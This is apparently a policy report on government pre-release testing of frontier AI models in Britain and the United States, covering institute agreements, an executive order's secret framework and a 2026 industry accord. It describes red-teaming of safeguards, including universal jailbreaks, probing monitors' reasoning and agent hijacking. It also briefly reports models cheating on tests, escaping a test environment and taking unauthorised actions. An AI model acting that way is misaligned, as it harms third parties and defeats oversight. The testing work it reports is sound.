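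The American arrangement was more formal. On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, housed at the standards agency NIST, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, described a framework for access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The American institute would also suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with the British institute. The two institutes had agreed that April to test models jointly and share access to them. The announcement did not define a major model, give a minimum period for testing, or mention any duty to delay a release if the tests went badly.

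The same three companies still form the core of the British arrangement. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that UK AISI got access to their "recent core frontier models" before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Google DeepMind signed a further research agreement in December 2025, and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with the institute on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The minister did not list Meta or xAI. In the United States, a separate framework with a classified threshold has covered models with strong hacking abilities since June 2026.

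### A joint test, step by step

Between May and August 2025, both institutes tested the defences of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that uses websites and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the tests.

UK AISI tried to get the products to help with biological weapons. A customer who tries this sees only the final answer. If an attack fails, the customer cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate monitor blocked the reply, and too many attempts may end in a ban. OpenAI gave the institute's testers much more:

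- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards
- versions of its models with some guardrails removed
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger
- tests with individual safeguards switched off, along with the system that bans accounts

The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. Reading a monitor's chain of thought let them see why it had caught one attack and missed another. They also had one safeguard switched off to find out whether the next would stop attacks on its own.

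UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards in rounds, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations so the testers could follow up on what they found. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws were simple configuration errors that let harmful material in or out unchecked. In response to the reports, OpenAI changed the products' code, corrected the way it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the classifiers that detect harmful content. It also measured its monitors against the universal jailbreaks UK AISI had discovered.

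According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks were still possible, but by the end they required sophisticated techniques. Developing one also set off many warnings, and an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finishing.

CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release to see whether an attacker could use it against its user. It found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The testers then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had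 logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

The institutes found problems that a well-funded company had missed. OpenAI was also putting its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other tests. Still, outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of what it fixed. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards, but refers readers to the companies' accounts for the rest.

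The results of such work also date quickly, so a government has to keep testing each new model. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the institute's testers had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. This was a different model and a different danger, so it does not show that the 2025 repairs had failed.

### What the institutes have found

Two competent institutes can test the same model and get different results. The British and American institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on December 5, 2024, and published their results 13 days after the release. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the American institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, while the best older model solved 35%. The British institute found that o1 solved 36% of the British institute's beginner-level challenges,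 while the best older model solved 46%.

The American gap is four challenges, and NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using software tools. The testers built workarounds but acknowledged that a better-tuned version might have scored higher. A regulator could reasonably conclude from these results that o1 was not far better at hacking than the older models, but could not rank it precisely against them.

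Later models did make large advances. In December 2025, UK AISI published its first report on trends in the models it tests, which CIR Magazine covered in *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. That year, for the first time, a model had completed an expert-level hacking task, which calls for up to ten years of experience. UK AISI also found that models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of biological and chemical knowledge, and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do.

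The AI Security Institute published these findings on hacking in 2026:

| Date | Models tested | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Significantly better than earlier models at simulated attacks with many steps |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The second model to complete one of these simulated attacks from start to finish |
| July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to the best closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier; the gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 |
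| July | Kimi K3 (jointly with CAISI) | Behind the leading American closed models |

One simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, according to The New York Times. These figures help officials judge what a score means, since few of them would know how to interpret a percentage on a set of hacking puzzles.

Anyone can download the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the institute could test both models without their developers' consent. The results also help governments estimate how long they have to prepare once a closed model learns to carry out a new kind of attack. A model that anyone can download may be able to do the same within about half a year.

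UK AISI's test results for Mythos Preview were especially valuable because they came out six days after Anthropic announced the model in April. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability, and UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. Its results let others compare Anthropic's alarming description with a test by an organization that was not selling the model.

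Some findings never become public. UK AISI, for example, withheld its biological results for o1 and shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. This is a reasonable way to handle dangerous information, and the agencies still learn what they need to know. But voters and legislators cannot tell whether the government has ignored a warning.

### What testers can miss

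A test that uncovers a dangerous ability proves that the model has it, but a test that uncovers nothing is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, particularly if the test was short. Suppose a safeguard has a flaw that testers would find, on average, once in every 40 hours. If discoveries come at random, the chance of missing it after h hours is e^(−h/40), which is 78% after 10 hours, 37% after 40 and 5% after 120. Criminals can keep trying for months once the model is on sale, so they may find a flaw that a short test missed.

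NIST described the o1 findings as preliminary because the institutes had limited time and resources, but it did not disclose how many days they had. SecureBio, an outside tester, had 22 days to examine GPT-6.2 Astra.

Testers' budgets also limit what they can learn. An AI agent can often solve harder problems with more compute, and the AI Security Institute found that raising the usual compute caps changed how capable models appeared and how fast they seemed to be improving. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A hostile government could spend more on a single attack than the institute spends on testing for it.

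Models can also distort the results by cheating. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so a high score does not always show the skill testers meant to measure. Testers can get closer to a model's full abilities by removing safeguards and connecting it to the internet, but this is risky. In UK AISI's own tests that month, agents took unauthorised actions that reached real people and systems.

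A result applies only to the version the institute tested. In 2025, for instance, UK AISI examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. A company may retrain a model or change its safeguards after testing, and the institute may not be able to test it again before release.

An institute also cannot test a model it has not heard of. Under the British arrangement, companies give access to their "core" frontier models, and a powerful model they never plan to sell may not count as core. UK AISI has made some progress on internal use, and in July 2026 it described early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies run internally. Those tests can show whether a company would notice its agents misbehaving, but officials still depend on the company to tell them which models those agents use.

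### Why companies agree to be tested

Companies get expert help from the institutes without having to hire the experts. UK AISI recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work for at most £145,000 a year. OpenAI wrote that outside experts help it spot problems it might otherwise miss.

Governments also know things about weapons and foreign hackers that companies do not. The National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security were among the agencies that lent experts for the American tests of o1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) cites governments' national security expertise as a reason to work with them. Anthropic gave the institutes access to its systems at several stages of development, when it could still easily act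 on what they found.

A government test also lends a company credibility. OpenAI listed trust and wider adoption of its products among the benefits of the 2025 work. Customers cannot inspect a safeguard, but they may be reassured that government hackers spent three months attacking it. Testing therefore helps a careful company stand out in what Akerlof called a market for lemons, where buyers cannot tell good products from bad, provided that the institute also tests the company's less careful competitors and publishes enough for customers to compare them.

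A company risks little by agreeing to be tested. The institutes report flaws to it privately, let it decide what to do about them, and cannot fine it or block a release. But a company that refuses faces no penalty beyond some bad publicity.

Companies may also hope to influence future laws. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems, for Congress to create a single national regime, and for CAISI to be strengthened for the purpose. In Britain, a company that opens its models to UK AISI gives ministers less reason to require access by law. Narayan defended voluntary testing in July 2026 but did not rule out legislation.

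### The request to keep models from British testers

In September 2026 the British learned that a company's willingness to have its models tested might not be enough to secure access. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to UK AISI, which it had never done before. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The British Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week.

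Politico reported the likely reason on September 24. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. The official's justification was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), and the official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, American testers must also have gone first with Mythos Preview in April and Astra in September.

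A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, while Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released on September 22. If British testers had not seen these three models by then, they had lost the chance to do so before release.

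A test after release can still find problems, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that testers miss the period when a company can change its safeguards before launch. The institute could try Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, like any other customer. It had more reason to examine Mythos 5.1 itself, but even after release that version was open only to approved American organisations.

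According to Politico, the White House had asked the companies rather than ordered them, but Anthropic had good reason to listen. Kelly (2026) notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that in June the administration had temporarily barred foreign users from the previous generation, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. After that export ban, Anthropic may not have wanted to risk the consequences of refusing a request.

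The administration reversed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried Reuters' summary of a Telegraph report that developers could again give UK AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Narayan and says the restored access included Google DeepMind's unreleased models.

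British testers therefore lost access for a few weeks at most, but they could lose it again just as easily. A British law that made testing compulsory would not fully solve this. If the American government repeated its request, an American company would have to defy one of the two governments or keep its new model out of Britain.

### The American centre and the White House

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published on November 8, found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its public reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly stopped. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

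Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account broadly fits an earlier report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised that report on October 12. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the two men to help manage the centre. Cairncross's office had asked companies to keep their models from British testers.

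Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI, and had commissioned a report on the risks from his council of science advisers. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

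Political control could also make companies more guarded. The summer's export ban came after the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, warned that users could get round the models' guardrails. Whether or not CAISI's testers had found the weakness, companies could see that they might lose their foreign sales if the department learned of a flaw. A worried company could still let the centre test its models but give it only the access that an ordinary customer gets.

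The public needs published results to judge whether the centre is doing its job. If CAISSI reports a dangerous flaw and the White House does nothing, outsiders can now learn of it only from the company or an official. UK AISI has continued to publish unfavourable findings about American models. On September 28, four days after Politico reported the White House's request, the institute announced that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

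## The American early-access framework of June 2026

The Trump administration brought intelligence and security agencies into AI testing after Anthropic built a model that the company considered too dangerous to release to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in the major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software before criminals had anything similar.

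No federal law required Anthropic to tell the government about the model. Anthropic had agreed to give CAISI access to its major new models, and American testers probably saw this one before British testers did. But CAISI did not announce agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI until May 5, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). If one of those companies had built the model first, officials might have learned of it only when the company announced it publicly.

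### The 90-day draft

An early, unsigned draft of the executive order would have made early access compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The version that the White House showed companies on May 19 was voluntary, but it called on developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release and to give operators of critical infrastructure early access, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) described the period as "up to" 90 days, a much weaker request, since a company could satisfy it by submitting a model a week before release.

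Trump called off the signing on May 21, while executives he had invited were on their way to the ceremony. He said the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks among those who had objected. OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

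The objection to 90 days had some merit. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each replaced a flagship model in less than 11 weeks, so a company that held each model back for 90 days could have finished a better one before the first went on sale.

### What section 3 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2 with the period cut to 30 days. Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days to set up a test and a framework for early access.

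A model counts as a covered frontier model if it scores high enough on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, sets the threshold. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, but need not consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and helps to design the framework. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know the threshold.

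A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That release may come weeks before the public one, although news reports often described the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum period, so a developer that offered two days would be within its terms.

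The order promises "appropriate" protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, safeguards against hackers and disloyal insiders, and limits on how the government may use the model. It leaves the details to the framework. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate agreement or existing law.

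Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. The stated aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure. Another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get help.

Nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers keep control over when they release their models. But this limits only what officials may do under section 3. The order leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

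### One model's path through the framework

A developer might finish training a model in December 2026 and plan to give it to 50 banks, utilities and software companies on March 1, 2027, and to the public on April 1.

1. **Asking.** In early January the developer asks whether the model is covered, and officials run the classified tests. If the model falls below the threshold, the process ends there, even if the model could help someone build a biological weapon.
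2. **Access.** The model passes the threshold, so the developer can open it to officials on January 30, 30 days before the partners are due to get it. According to people briefed on the framework, whom Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites, the model would sit in a high-security environment during the review, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it.
3. **Choosing partners.** The developer sends the national cyber director's office a list of customers it would like to include. Officials clear 45 of the 50.
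4. **Early release.** The 45 partners get the model on March 1 and have a month to find and repair flaws in their own systems.
5. **Public release.** The developer puts the model on sale on April 1. It has needed nobody's permission.

If the testers discover in February that the model can shut down a power grid, they can warn the developer and ask it to wait, but officials would need legal authority from outside section 3 to stop the release.

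The developer might instead decide in January to keep the model for its own researchers. The 30 days of access would then never begin, because there would be no planned release to count back from. The government would know about the model only because the developer had voluntarily asked whether it was covered.

Even when everything goes to plan, section 3 covers officials' access to a model but not disclosure of how the company trained it, the results of its own tests or what went wrong during development. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies in August to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Testing those versions makes the results more relevant to what customers will use but leaves less time to fix a serious problem.

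### An unpublished rulebook

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework had been finished by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials showed the framework to companies in Washington, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish it. Watson and Rinaldi (2026), in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, reported for CBS News that this was still the plan on September 10.

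The companies at the meeting came away with little more information than outsiders had. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Sources told Axios that the framework described a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defined neither phrase. One source summed up the government's message to industry as "you know what I mean". The order, by contrast, defines a covered model by a benchmark threshold, and a model could meet one description without meeting the other.

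The framework excluded models with downloadable weights. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told companies they might add these models later. The exclusion matters because the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. An open model could therefore gain the same abilities that had made a closed model subject to review, and its developer could release it without showing it to anyone.

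Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The act gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The group complained that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Its lawsuit called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

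The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that he learned little from them except that two officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had been part of the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the documents naming trusted partners, the legal basis, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the national cyber director's office refused on October 30 to release anything.

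The refusal came with an index of the 30 records the government had found, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

| Withheld record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, privileged advice |
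| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | May 24 | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners officials had cleared | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

Outsiders learned more from this index than from the 132 pages. It shows that the framework is only seven pages long, that companies have submitted lists of customers, and that officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished. None of the listed records sets out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

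One of those reasons, the national security exemption, is hard to reconcile with what the White House said earlier. The exemption covers properly classified information, but the executive order classifies the benchmark and not the framework. When Axios asked about the framework in August, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either the government has since classified the framework or the official was mistaken.

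### Which developers have taken part

Nobody has published a list of participants. In *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies at the August meeting, and Mitchell adds Google. Attending a meeting does not commit a company to anything, though. Many developers of less advanced systems will also probably never have a covered model.

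The evidence is better for three companies. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on July 9. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Anthropic said in September that it was working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.1, which fits the messages in the index. These dealings began before the framework existed, so the framework may record what the companies were already doing.

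The government most clearly affected a company's schedule when it used compulsion. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic disabled the models for everyone (Kahn 2026). Anthropic and the government then worked together on security, and on June 30, after customers had been without the models for 18 days, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls.

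The effect of voluntary reviews is harder to measure. Forlini gives no starting date for the government's work with OpenAI or Google, so readers cannot tell whether that work delayed either launch. A full 30-day review would last about two-fifths as long as the companies' autumn flagship models stayed current, but it need not add a month to the schedule, because government testers could work during the same weeks as outside testers such as SecureBio.

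### What secrecy protects

The case for a classified benchmark is strong. An attacker could learn from the tests which methods the NSA considers most dangerous and which defences it expects to fail. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and one that knew the threshold could aim just below it. Protecting the names of trusted partners also makes sense, at least for a while, because thieves could use a list of banks and utilities with early access to a powerful hacking model to work out where to steal it.

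Secrecy may also persuade companies to reveal more, since telling a few officials in confidence costs them less than telling competitors and customers.

None of this explains why the public cannot know how long a review lasts, which officials take part or what happens if the tests go badly. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying the framework is still evolving. Governments routinely publish rules and then amend them, so this is a weak reason to withhold a version companies are already expected to follow.

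UK AISI keeps its most sensitive findings private but publishes others, including its assessment of Mythos Preview, which shows that a government can protect dangerous details and still inform the public. In the United States, by contrast, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments until the executive order was in operation, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026).

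### Informing a government and informing the public

If the framework works perfectly, the NSA will know how well each covered model can hack before anyone outside the developer and the government can use it. The agencies can then repair their own systems and warn power grid operators. This is much better than waiting for a company's announcement. But Congress, state regulators, allied governments and the public will know no more than before, and the White House, like the companies, will now know more than they do. They cannot compare a company's model report with the government's results.

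Secrecy also weakens the pressure on companies to take part, because customers, investors and legislators cannot penalise a company for staying out without knowing that it did. When a developer releases a powerful model without mentioning a government review, outsiders cannot tell whether the model fell below the threshold, was reviewed in secret or skipped review. The government could fix much of this by publishing the name of each model it reviewed and the dates of the review, neither of which would reveal a method of attack.

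The public might also want to know about dangers that the framework does not cover. The tests measure hacking, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High on biological weapons and AI self-improvement, but such ratings would not bring a model under the order. Neither would evidence that a model hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it. Starting with hacking has some merit, since the NSA understands it well and the harm is immediate. But officials who see only what the framework requires could get an incomplete picture of a model's dangers.

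The framework also omits accidents. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Axios's sources said the final framework still had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. Reviewing a model shortly before release would not have revealed what it had done inside the company weeks earlier.

### Who gets the model first

A bank with early access to a model like Mythos can find its own weaknesses before criminals do, while a competitor without it has to wait. Critics worry that officials will use their say over who gets early access to reward friends and punish opponents. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

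This concern has a precedent in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. The dispute arose because Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September.

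If officials were left out, the developer would choose alone and would have reason to favour its best customers. A rural hospital might be badly exposed to hackers and still be of no commercial interest to Anthropic. Officials could add such organisations to the list. But according to the government's index, the cleared partners came from the companies' own customer lists, so a hospital that was not already a customer may have had little chance of being cleared.

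Secrecy also favours the largest companies, which commented on the draft and saw the final text. Companies outside the meeting have to guess what the government expects. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small company that builds an unexpectedly strong model could lose weeks finding out whom to call.

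### How voluntary the scheme is

The order contains no penalty for refusing. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise clients of the law firm Skadden that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal help with cybersecurity or becoming trusted partners themselves. Another law firm, WilmerHale, expects that the voluntary terms may be added to procurement standards and contracts over time.

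For a company that sells to the government, even a small risk of losing business can outweigh the cost of taking part. Suppose a developer has federal contracts worth $400 million, and a 30-day delay would cost it $50 million in sales. It would do better to accept the delay if refusing would raise its chance of losing those contracts by more than 12.5 percentage points. The company can make this calculation without any threat from officials, particularly after it has seen the Pentagon blacklist a competitor.

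The government also needs the companies, which limits how hard it can push them. Two months after the Pentagon's decision, the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies bypass it and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Export controls can hurt a developer with foreign customers or foreign staff even if it has no federal contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that when the government relaxed the ban on Fable 5, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent two weeks with Anthropic ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. The ban did not rest on section 3, so the clause against licensing offered no protection. A developer deciding whether to offer the government 30 days with its next model knows that officials can take the model off the market anyway, and that early access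 lets them raise objections before customers depend on the model.

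## The September 2026 White House accord and its outside auditors

The June framework lets officials test how well a model can hack, but they learn little from it about how the developer controls the model. On September 29, 2026, leaders of six companies promised President Trump that outside auditors would examine their controls. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not among them. The accord followed a series of accidents in which companies' models got into other organisations' systems.

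### Four layers of control

The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the ANI news agency, quotes or paraphrases most of it. Each company promised to set up four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from breaking into computer systems.
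2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and update them as models improve. The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, but that the companies will carry them out whether or not a law requires it.

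The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they should cover models that a company never releases. The 2023 commitments on public reporting left those models out.

### The December deadlines

The accord itself set no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them from a White House statement:

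| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The White House's list names SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI, which the accord named. The promises are still voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which broke the news, as calling the accord "nonbinding".

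The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies have no common deadline for putting the technical controls into operation, fixing the problems that auditors find or agreeing on shared standards. The order of the existing deadlines is also a little odd. The deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for having any standards to audit against, and the board committees may meet before the auditors have found anything. This could still work if the auditors help improve the standards and the committees use their first meeting to decide what the auditors will examine.

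Even so, these deadlines are an improvement on 2023, when the White House set none. From January 1, a reporter or a member of Congress can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will have missed a date it agreed to. But the roadmap is the only item on the list that companies have to announce, so a company could meet the other deadlines without telling the public who its auditor is.

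### Where the findings go

In the text that ANI reported, the accord provides for the auditor's findings to go to the company's own board committee, but not to a regulator, the White House or the public. The accord nevertheless promises that the four layers will give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology. Customers and the public would have to base that confidence on what the company chose to disclose, which could be only that it had completed an independent audit, even if the findings were damning.

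The lack of a deadline for finishing audits makes bad results easier to hide, as Dye's model predicts. If every company had to complete an audit by June, outsiders would know in July that each had a report, and could treat a refusal to discuss it as a sign of bad results. Without a deadline, a company can always say that its audit is still under way.

Reports to the board may help inside the company, where directors often know less than executives. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A safety team and an auditor who both reported to independent directors could have taken such warnings to people who could overrule the executives. But the accord does not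 ask the directors to pass what they learn on to anyone else.

Officials might still learn of the findings indirectly. The task force can ask about them when it meets the companies, but the companies need not answer. Courts can order a company to hand over documents in a lawsuit, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI already faces a class action over one of its accidents. The prospect of court-ordered disclosure gives companies a reason to prefer auditors who put little in writing.

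### What an audit can find

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, described in January what a serious audit of an AI developer would involve. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several co-authors belong to organisations that could carry them out, so they have an interest in the demand for auditors. They define four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions:

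| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Undisclosed training runs, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Samples of logs and training data, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs, problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
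| 3. High | Several years | All models, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
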